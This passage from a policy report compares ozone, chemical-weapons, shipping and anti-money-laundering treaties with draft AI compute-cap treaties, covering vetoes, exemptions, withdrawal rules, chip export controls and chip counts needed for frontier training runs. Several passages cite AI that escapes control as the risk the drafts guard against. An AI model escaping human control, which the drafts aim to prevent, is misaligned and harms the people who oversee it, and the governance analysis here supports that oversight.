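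The treaty also helps developing countries pay to comply. Under UNEP's *Article 10*, a Multilateral Fund meets "all agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. Industrial countries pay into it according to the scale used for UN contributions. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both developing and industrial countries. Most aid funds give donors more control, and *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls this equal voting power "almost revolutionary".

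IGSD (2023), an environmental institute in Washington, puts past contributions to the fund at an average of about $500 million every three years, a modest sum for a global programme. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund in 1990. A developing country that can't comply because the money or technology hasn't arrived can also formally notify the other members, who then suspend any proceedings against it until they have considered its case.

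The ozone fund could work out the cost of a new compressor line because substitutes for CFCs existed. It would be harder to work out what to pay a country for not training an AI model, because nobody knows what the model would have earned.

### Chemical sales to non-members

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans or restricts trade with non-members, depending on the chemical. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous, only to other members. Since April 2000 the same has applied to Schedule 2, which includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Members may sell Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, to a non-member country if its government certifies that the buyer will use them for permitted purposes and not pass them on.

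Only four states remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Its trade rules must have mattered little to at least some of them. Egypt links its position to Israel's nuclear weapons, a security concern that outweighs losing access to some industrial chemicals. Governments that see AI as vital to their security might be just as willing to accept a trade penalty.

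### The same standards for every ship in port

Shipping raises a different problem, because an owner can register a ship in almost any country, including one that has not accepted a costly treaty. Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, therefore requires members to apply its rules to the ships of non-members as far as necessary to ensure that these ships receive "no more favourable treatment". *What is the "no more favourable treatment" clause* (Lo Piccolo, 2022), a note on the Bahamas Maritime Authority's help site, explains that the clause protects ships registered in ratifying countries from a competitive disadvantage.

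Port inspectors enforce the rule. A ship from a non-party has no MARPOL certificate, so inspectors must check whether it meets an equivalent standard, and they can detain it if it doesn't. RISK4SEA's *1.5 Ships of Non-Parties*, a copy of the inspection procedures, lists similar clauses in treaties on ship safety, crew training, hull paint and ballast water.

This does not impose a treaty on a state without its consent, because a country controls its own ports and may set conditions for entering them. That basis also limits the rule's reach. *The international regulatory framework for preventing pollution from ships* (2025), from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, notes that a non-party's ship cannot be prosecuted under MARPOL outside a member's waters. A ship that trades only between non-members escapes the rule.

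The EU AI Act already treats foreign companies that sell models in Europe in much the same way. But a ship has to enter a port to earn money, while an AI developer could train a model and use it at home, for research or for its own government, without needing access to a foreign market.

### Blacklists for banks

Governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. They did so without a treaty, and its standards are formally recommendations. In 2000 and 2001, FATF examined 47 countries and territories against 25 criteria and listed 23 as non-cooperative, according to its *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*. The list was empty by October 2006. The Pacific island of Nauru got off it by abolishing about 400 shell banks, which existed only on paper.

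FATF keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates. In *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), FATF asks all countries to make their banks check transactions with "black list" countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were still on the black list after a meeting on 30 October. Only Iran and North Korea face countermeasures so far.

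Countries can leave the lists. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), Côte d'Ivoire left the grey list two years after joining it in October 2024. It had carried out an agreed plan covering bank supervision and company ownership, and inspectors had visited.

It is less clear why listing works. The political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks and investors move money out of listed countries, which gives those governments a reason to reform. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reconsider the evidence for this explanation in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* and call it mixed. Governments may also reform to avoid embarrassment, or because they get technical help. This matters for AI because a list of uncooperative countries would put little pressure on a government if investors kept funding its data centres.

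### Threats that members would carry out

Barrett argues that a treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and make them change their behaviour substantially. A treaty can easily achieve one or two of these at the expense of the rest. Almost every country joined the 1992 UN climate convention and all of them complied, but it required no country to cut emissions.

A penalty deters only if the countries threatening it are willing to impose it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the emissions of industrial countries, did not meet this condition. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But that country also had to agree to its next limit, so it could insist on one high enough to cancel the penalty. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its Kyoto target, and its government had given up on meeting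 the target.

Members of the ozone treaty had a better reason to carry out their threat to ban CFC imports from non-members. A ban would have kept production from moving to those countries, which would have helped the members that imposed it. According to Barrett, the threat was credible enough that they never had to impose the ban. He doubts that broad trade sanctions would work as well for climate change. Threats of severe sanctions are harder to believe because the sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and countries that think the treaty is unfair may retaliate.

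### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested how large a trade penalty would have to be. He started from the reason that countries do too little on their own. Each one counts only the climate damage it suffers itself, so in his simplest model:

carbon price a country chooses alone = its share of world output × global damage per tonne

In one model of climate agreements, if a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of world output, acting alone, will set a carbon price of only $2.50 a tonne. Agreements without penalties do little better. As more countries join, the agreed price rises and each member gains more by leaving and enjoying the others' cuts, so stable groups have only two or three members.

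Nordhaus then let club members put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country joins the club by adopting a minimum carbon price. In one example, with a $25 price and all other rich countries inside, the United States gains $8.2 billion a year by staying out if there is no tariff. With a 4 per cent tariff, it gains $44.1 billion a year by joining.

He ran the model for 15 regions, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent and four carbon prices. No region joined when the tariff was zero. The table shows the conditions under which the club worked.

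| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if everyone joins | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | About 2% |
| $25 | 18% | About 2% |
| $50 | 36% | About 5%, for nearly the full benefit |
| $100 | 72% | More than 10% for everyone to join |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff's cost to outsiders stays the same. At medium tariffs, so few regions join the $100 club that the average carbon price worldwide is lower than with the $50 club. The burden also differs between regions. Canada joins in 88 per cent of the versions with a tariff, but South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on coal, joins in only 45 per cent.

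These results depend on generous assumptions. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, that governments care only about their national income, and that members make no payments to one another, although he would excuse the poorest countries. He also assumes that the tariffs benefit the countries that levy them, as small tariffs can in theory. He accepts that the penalty would conflict with current trade law, which governments would first have to amend, and he warns of the danger to the trading system.

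Nordhaus's climate club model fits AI less well than climate in two ways. First, a government that expects AI to bring military power is weighing more than national income, so a tariff of a few per cent might not persuade it to join. Second, emissions cuts are cumulative, so a climate club that includes most of the world achieves most of the benefit, but a single holdout might be enough to defeat an AI agreement if one sufficiently large training run could cause a catastrophe. Nordhaus leaves catastrophic thresholds out of his model and says they raise different problems for its design.

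### How much did the trade ban achieve?

The OECD counted 163 ratifications of the Montreal Protocol in a 1997 study. In 2009 the protocol and the Vienna Convention, on which it is based, became the first UN treaties ratified by every UN member state. South Korea, a frequent example of the trade ban's influence, had been expanding its CFC production but joined the protocol in 1992, when it risked losing export markets for products containing CFCs.

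*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) also offers some statistical support, finding that countries opening up to trade ratified the protocol's amendments faster. This association may not be causal, because governments that favour open trade may also favour environmental treaties.

The ban also started from conditions that Barrett calls unusually favourable. Ozone loss harms every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. A compute cap would offer the leading AI companies no comparable new market.

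### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

The clearest breach of the ozone treaty happened inside a member state. Developing countries had to end CFC production by 2010, and the Multilateral Fund had paid China to close its plants. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that worldwide emissions of CFC-11, mainly used to make foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 25 per cent, after 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings still leak the gas, but those leaks should have been shrinking.

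A second team, led by Matthew Rigby, traced much of the rise in 2019. It worked in steps:

- Stations in South Korea and Japan recorded pulses of CFC-11 when the wind blew from the Chinese mainland.
- The researchers used weather models to work backwards from those readings to the likely sources.
- They estimated that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

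That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. No one could locate the rest, because large parts of the world have no suitable station nearby. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

China inspected foam and chemical companies, shut down illegal production and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 average, and emissions from eastern China had dropped sharply. The episode ended quickly, so it probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

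The ban on trade with non-parties did not apply to China, which was a party. For a member that can't stop producing a chemical on time, the only restriction in UNEP's *Article 4A* is a ban on exporting used and recycled stocks. The other members imposed no trade penalty on China, but they had restricted Russia's CFC exports after it announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline. Donors later paid to close its CFC factories.

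Barrett had warned in general terms that trade restrictions must also apply to members that break the rules, or countries could join to avoid both the limit and the penalty. The breach came to light because the gas drifts across borders and scientists in neighbouring countries could measure it. A training run releases nothing comparable, so neighbouring countries would have to rely on satellites, chip records or informers. Even for ozone, monitoring coverage is still patchy, and the treaty's 2025 budget set aside $400,000 to assess possible sites for measuring regional emissions, according to UNEP.

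### Are trade penalties themselves discriminatory?

Countries that face these measures often say that they are treated unequally, and in a plain sense they are, because members trade freely with one another but not with them. Defenders reply that the penalty depends on what a country does, not on which country it is. A country outside the ozone treaty could end the trade ban by joining, while Germany could do nothing to escape the limits imposed on it in 1919.

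How good this reply is depends on whether a country can escape the penalty by behaving well without joining.

| Measure | What an outsider loses | How it can regain access |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in CFCs and listed products | Join, or have the members find it in full compliance |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Trade in Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals | Join |
| MARPOL | Port access for substandard ships | Bring each ship up to standard |
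| FATF lists | Easy dealings with foreign banks | Complete the agreed reforms |
| Nordhaus's club | Tariff-free exports to members | Adopt the minimum carbon price |

MARPOL is the easiest to defend because its rules apply to each ship individually, and members' ships must meet the same standard. The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to defend because a non-member with no chemical weapons loses the same trade as one with a secret arsenal. Supporters can answer that no one can confirm a non-member's good behaviour without the inspections that come with membership.

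Under world trade law, similarly, a restriction based on conduct can be lawful, but it can still discriminate if the country applying it is harder on some offenders than on others. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries whose boats did not protect sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that such a conservation measure could be lawful, but that the United States had applied it unfairly by giving some countries more time and help than others. The United States then offered the complainants talks and accepted other methods that protected turtles equally well, and the judges upheld the revised ban in 2001.

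FATF has faced that charge. In its first lists, it judged mostly small non-members by criteria that a club of mainly rich countries had written without giving them an equal say. It has since put some of its own members on the grey list, including Turkey and South Africa. But it never listed the United States, even though a 2016 evaluation found that the country fell well short on identifying the real owners of companies. FATF can reply that listing depends on a country's overall score and not on one failing. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* says that FATF has adopted a new evaluation of the United States, due for publication in December.

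The same standard can also be much harder for a poor country to meet. According to The Tribune, assessors rated 84 per cent of the results they measured in the least developed countries as low in effectiveness. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that FATF has agreed to give such countries more support and tailored assessments. The ozone treaty gave poorer countries more time from the start, and soon afterwards money as well. A compute treaty that denied chips to non-parties would need something similar for poorer states to see joining as a real choice.

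Not everyone can join a treaty, either. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not become a party to the Montreal Protocol. It phased out CFCs anyway, largely to protect its exports. Taiwan is also home to the chipmaker TSMC, and a compute treaty that offered relief only to member states would exclude it. FATF avoids this problem by assessing "jurisdictions" rather than states, and Taiwan belongs to its regional partner body under the name Chinese Taipei.

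## Do the proposed AI treaties treat all states alike?

The draft treaties on AI training mostly set the same limit for every member, but far fewer of them give members an equal say. The most detailed draft gives the United States and China powers that no other member would have. Several drafts would also deny AI chips to countries that don't join, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade in CFCs.

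Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture wrote a short treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). That autumn, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a joint laboratory that could keep training large models while everyone else stopped. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. *Taking control* (Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) combines the cap and the laboratory.

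Two later drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher and colleagues then published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Superintelligence here means AI far better than humans at every cognitive task.

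| Draft | Ban on training | Exemptions | Who decides | Non-parties | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap, 2023 | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | None | All parties review the cap yearly; a future agency adjusts it | No trade rule | Six months' notice |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | One joint laboratory | No voting rules | No AI chips | No rule |
| Draft with the 2025 book | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for existing models | Case by case | A council of 15, mostly by majority | No AI chips | Twelve months' notice, and checks that the state can't exceed the limits afterwards |
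| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | The same | Case by case | The United States and China, each with a veto | No AI chips | The same |

### Where the limit falls

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below current practice, since the Grok 4 run was about 500 times larger. The strict caps that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from this level up to 10²⁷ FLOP. At $2 an hour for each H100 and 40 per cent of peak speed, a run at the lowest cap costs about $1.4 million and one at the highest costs about $1.4 billion. A low cap spreads access more evenly, because most governments and many universities could afford to train up to it, but it also takes the most away from the leaders.

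The drafts treat existing models differently. Miotti would require members to ban the possession or use of any model above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would force companies such as OpenAI to withdraw their best products. Scher and colleagues would let such models stay in use but limit any further training run on them to 10²³ FLOP. Miotti's version is better for latecomers because nobody could keep a model larger than others may build, but it is probably unenforceable for open models.

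Leaving old models in service also assumes that they are safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their draft, argues that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training. Inspectors might check that chips run only approved models. The owners of the strongest models would then need permission to use them, which would shrink their advantage but give a lot of power to whoever approved the models.

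Scher and colleagues also propose limits on hardware. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared building where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s could pass 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training would start, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Both estimates assume efficient use of a fast, low-precision number format.

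Members would have 120 days to find and move everything larger. A company with 100,000 chips could leave them in place and let inspectors in, while a university with 100 chips would probably have to send them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a mild burden because many customers already rent computing power that way.

Companies could keep running old models in these buildings. Inspectors might connect the chips with slow network cables, which are good enough for running a model but too slow for large-scale training with 2025 methods.

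### Exemptions and the joint laboratory

Miotti's ban covers both civilian and military models, and governments may resist that. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain and others have signed, does not require members to apply it to activities that protect their national security, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

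Scher and colleagues do not exempt armies either, but foreign inspectors could have less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring. They concede that different inspection rules could damage the agreement if members thought the rules unfair. The states with the largest armed forces and intelligence agencies would benefit most from such rules, and some of those states also have the greatest means to cheat.

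The agreement would create a technical body to run it day to day. This body could exempt particular projects from the ban, such as self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests, but either the United States or China could veto an exemption.

The joint laboratory would be a much larger exemption. In the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues, members would order companies that rent out computing power to block any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and only the laboratory could exceed that limit. It would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Its researchers would look for designs they could prove safe and build more capable models only if they succeeded.

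All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medical treatments. The plan calls for broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research, so members would not have equal access. Researchers would have to pass security checks, and the plan aims for wide international representation among them only as far as possible. It sets no voting rules, which leaves open who would control the world's only frontier models.

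One objection is that any such exemption defeats the purpose of a cap. If runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are safe, governments will want them for their own projects. If nobody knows how to do them safely, a model that escapes control is just as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a company. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that stops countries but lets a more trusted group continue.

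The laboratory would have no rivals, so it could more easily stop when something looked wrong than competing companies could. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for safer designs. They also warn that if methods discovered in the laboratory leaked, they could make ordinary large models much more capable.

A second ceiling would limit the danger. Even the joint laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP under Tolga Bilge's proposal, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

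Miotti's treaty text contains no exemption for a laboratory, but it provides for talks on an agency that would study highly powerful systems. The agency would be able to lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. It probably could not get that evidence without building something close to human-level AI.

### One rule and two vetoes

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. The council can act only if both countries agree, and each can veto the technical body's decisions.

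Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take about $70,000 worth of chip time. The run is well below the ban but above the level at which monitoring starts, so several things must happen:

- Brazil reports the run in advance and gives the technical body supervised access to all the code and training data.
- An American and a Chinese inspector come to the site and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
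- Both inspectors approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
- During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and pause the run if it sees worrying behaviour.

An American company would need the same two signatures, so the Chinese government could stop a training run in California. This rule would treat the United States and China equally, but Brazil would have no inspector in either country. The technical body would also have to share everything it learned with the American and Chinese governments, but it would have no duty to share it with other members.

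Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, neither the country requesting an inspection nor the country to be inspected takes part in the decision. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two governments watching each other with satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

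The council could also amend the agreement, and its amendments would bind every party once both council members consented. Other countries could suggest amendments, which the council could reject, and attend a review conference every three years. A country that rejected an amendment would have to obey it or leave the agreement, whereas normally it would keep its old obligations. In return for this control, the United States and China would pay the whole regular budget.

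Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on practical grounds. No agreement can work without the two countries that lead AI development, and they expect each to insist on checking the other for itself. A small council can also react faster when the technology changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The double veto would also make it hard to loosen the limits under short-term pressure. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow through bargaining, since other powerful states will join only if the agreement suits them.

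These are good reasons to give both countries a veto over raising the cap, but weaker reasons to make a small Brazilian project need approval from both. The United States and China might each worry that the other was training a model through a friendly country, but inspectors from a neutral agency could check for that, just as such inspectors check chemical plants.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which came with the book, would use such an agency and has the same numerical limits. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on a 15-member council, and the other ten seats go to elected members from different regions. Every council member has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions, including the approval of challenge inspections, need a majority, but exemptions from the training limits need two-thirds. All parties set the budget and overall policy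 at a yearly conference, with one vote each.

The process would also be easier for the Brazilian university. It could go ahead with its run if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days, and the agency would keep the details confidential unless it found a violation.

If all 15 council members voted, eight of them could order an inspection in the United States over its government's objection. That is fairer to most countries, but either the United States or China could wreck the treaty by refusing to join on those terms. The later draft gives up members' equal say to make joining easier for those two countries. It is doubtful that it had to give up so much, since both governments might be satisfied with a veto over the cap itself, without one over everyone's medium-sized runs.

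Miotti leaves most of these questions to later talks. His treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries had ratified it, so no government could prevent it from starting. It could also take effect without covering any frontier developer. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

### What countries outside would lose

Miotti's text has no rule on trade with non-parties. Scher and colleagues' proposal would normally deny non-parties both AI chips and the equipment for making them. Selling them other advanced chips, including phone processors, would need authorisation. Non-parties could still rent AI chips inside member countries, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues mention banning this as a possible next step.

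Joining would not bring equal access either. A member could normally buy AI chips, but would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy chipmaking equipment. They would consider the risk that the buyer might pass the equipment on or later withdraw from the agreement. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year. India, for example, might be free to use chips but never get permission to build an advanced factory. Countries that already have chip industries would keep their lead as long as the agreement lasted.

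The draft also allows force as a last resort. If there were credible evidence that any state was working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, a member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a treaty cannot bind non-members to that promise without their consent.

Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how far it lets a state strike first. The threat of a strike formally applies to every country, but few could carry it out, and hardly any would dare to bomb the United States or China.

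Taiwan could not easily join an AI treaty as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the NPT, but it says it follows that treaty's principles, and it lets in international inspectors under an agreement with the United States.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. Any state could in principle qualify, but the rule would bind importers much more tightly than countries that make their own chips.

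Belfield's paper also sets out a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the frontier training runs. Only allies could join, and good conduct alone would not qualify a country. Belfield argues that the project could be safer, more peaceful and more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single state. China would probably not see a project run by its rivals as more legitimate. The plan leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase, when the allies' project would already be running.

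Robert Trager and colleagues made a related proposal in 2023 for an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, against common standards of oversight. Certified countries could then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries specialised chips. Scholefield and colleagues give the proposal's compute threshold as 10²⁴ FLOP.

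Certification gives every country the same test, and a country can pass it without giving up a lead or accepting a lower rank. As with FATF's lists, though, its fairness would depend on who wrote the standards. An import ban might also do little harm to an uncertified country, because customs officers could rarely tell which products a company had made with AI.

For a country without a frontier developer, passing the test mainly secures the right to use technology from elsewhere. A 2025 blueprint from the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative proposes that such countries instead pool their resources to develop advanced models together. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop that project long before it matched today's best models. The cap would stop new American and Chinese training runs at the same point, but the two countries' existing models would stay ahead if the treaty left them in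 service.

### When the cap could rise

Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the temporary cap, such as years of successful research on aligning AI with human intentions and agreement among experts that the methods work. But the council would have to agree to any change, so either the United States or China could keep the cap in place for good, even if every other member wanted to lift it.

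Finke has studied this stage most closely, looking at a possible agreement between China and the NATO countries. The cap would apply for five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

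Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, a deadlock would therefore preserve the cap, so a government that benefits from the cap could keep it by refusing any change. Finke's plan would require members to reach a new agreement to keep the cap, which gives more leverage to a government that wants to resume training. If unanimity looked unlikely, Finke would consider letting a chosen group of members decide for everyone, which would again give members an unequal say.

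The condition for lifting the cap could also give some countries more influence than others. If the cap is lifted once governments have set up a single global AI project, a country whose participation is required could keep the cap in force by staying out. If it is lifted after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted the cap to stay could deliberately cause one.

Finke gives most weight to conditions that track the level of danger. The most accurate ones, such as progress in safety research, are harder to verify than a time limit, so members could argue for years about whether they had met them.

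### Leaving the agreement

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the case in which a member would most want to leave. In that case, a country outside the agreement that had been well behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the data centre. Members must be able to respond before it overtakes them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement by the time the data centre opened. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a survey Finke cites.

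The calculation assumes that members notice the construction at once and that the cap is near the size of current frontier runs. At a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider with 1,000 H100s could finish a run that size in about a month and might already have a building for the chips. Members that must give four months' notice would respond too late.

If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Members then generally could not leave unilaterally under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention. Article 62 might still let them leave after an unforeseen fundamental change, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress could count as one.

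Unlike Finke, who allows a quick exit, Scher and colleagues would make leaving slow and difficult. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face force after leaving. Article XV of the earlier draft, in *If Anyone Builds It*, sets the same notice period and also requires a departing state to help inspectors certify that it can no longer train above the limits.

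A short notice period with no further conditions favours countries that have frontier developers. The United States could announce its departure and resume large training runs four months later, so the other members would have to take a threat to leave seriously. A country with no such developers would gain almost nothing by leaving. In principle, the surrender rule reverses this advantage, because the country with the most chips has the most to give up. But American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and no other member could easily force the United States to surrender it.

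Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make the rule more credible but include none of them in their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build locks into all new AI chips, which would stop working unless several members kept renewing their approval. Or members could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew. Moving data centres abroad would give some smaller states leverage over the United States and China, which no provision in the draft does.

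## Could a country outside an agreement train a frontier model anyway?

Most of the draft treaties would deny AI chips to countries that refuse to join. Whether that would stop a country from training a frontier model depends on how many chips it needs and how else it could get them. The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, so China already provides some evidence of what a determined country can do under such restrictions.

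### How many chips would it need?

The length of a training run follows from its size and the hardware:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed in FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × 86,400)

Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years in the faster number format that Scher and colleagues assume. Even 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak would take about 145 days to repeat the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run of Grok 4, still the largest known to Epoch AI. If the guesses of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos are right, those 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to match the frontier.

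The table gives times for other amounts of hardware, also at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | What has about that many | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | The most a data centre may rent to a Chinese company without a US licence | 39 days | 13 months | 53 years |
| 10,000 | The smallest site that satellites reliably find | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
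| 81,000 | Huawei's data centre at Horinger in China | 9 hours | 4 days | 6 months |
| 1 million | All the AI chips in the world with no known owner, roughly | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2 weeks |

These times cover only the final training run. Transformer reports that AI companies also use a lot of compute on experiments to find methods that work. A country outside the agreement can skip some of those experiments by copying what others publish.

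Without a treaty, a country that took four years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's would end up with a badly outdated model, because the largest runs grow about fivefold a year. A treaty that capped its members' runs would curb that growth, so a slow outsider would have a better chance of reaching the frontier.

### US chip controls

American export controls restrict hardware and not training runs, but they are the nearest existing thing to an international limit on frontier developers, and they sort countries by name. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI diffusion rule, which put every country into one of three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025):

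- The United States and 18 named allies could have unlimited chips.
- BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and 23 countries under an American arms embargo, including China.
- Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), and could get up to double that by giving Washington security commitments.

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the default allocation came to about 50,000 H100s. A country that put its whole allocation into one project could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 290 days.

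The list of allies in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) shows how awkward it is to name countries. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, although all 27 share a single market. It also included Taiwan, which would be much harder to arrange in a treaty between states.

The diffusion rule never took practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but kept the older controls on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

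It then relaxed those as well. President Trump announced in December 2025 that China could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip with about the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January, with officials deciding case by case. The text published by GovInfo (2026) requires the exporter to certify that American customers have enough of the chips. According to Pillsbury, a company's shipments of each product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. This is a fixed ratio like those the naval powers used, but China never agreed to it.

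The decision could have greatly increased China's computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that three million H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing has avoided the chips to develop its own industry, according to a September report carried by NDTV.

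In November 2026 BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule and issued a new rule on rented chips. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s and counts 22 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

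The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor can't. The risk of diversion may well differ between them, but the exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, not on its record.

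BIS's authority over rented computing is as doubtful as its authority to restrict Anthropic's models, for much the same reasons. According to a note by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it that power but was not yet law in mid-November. Legislators were also considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy American models. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

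### Existing stocks and smuggled chips

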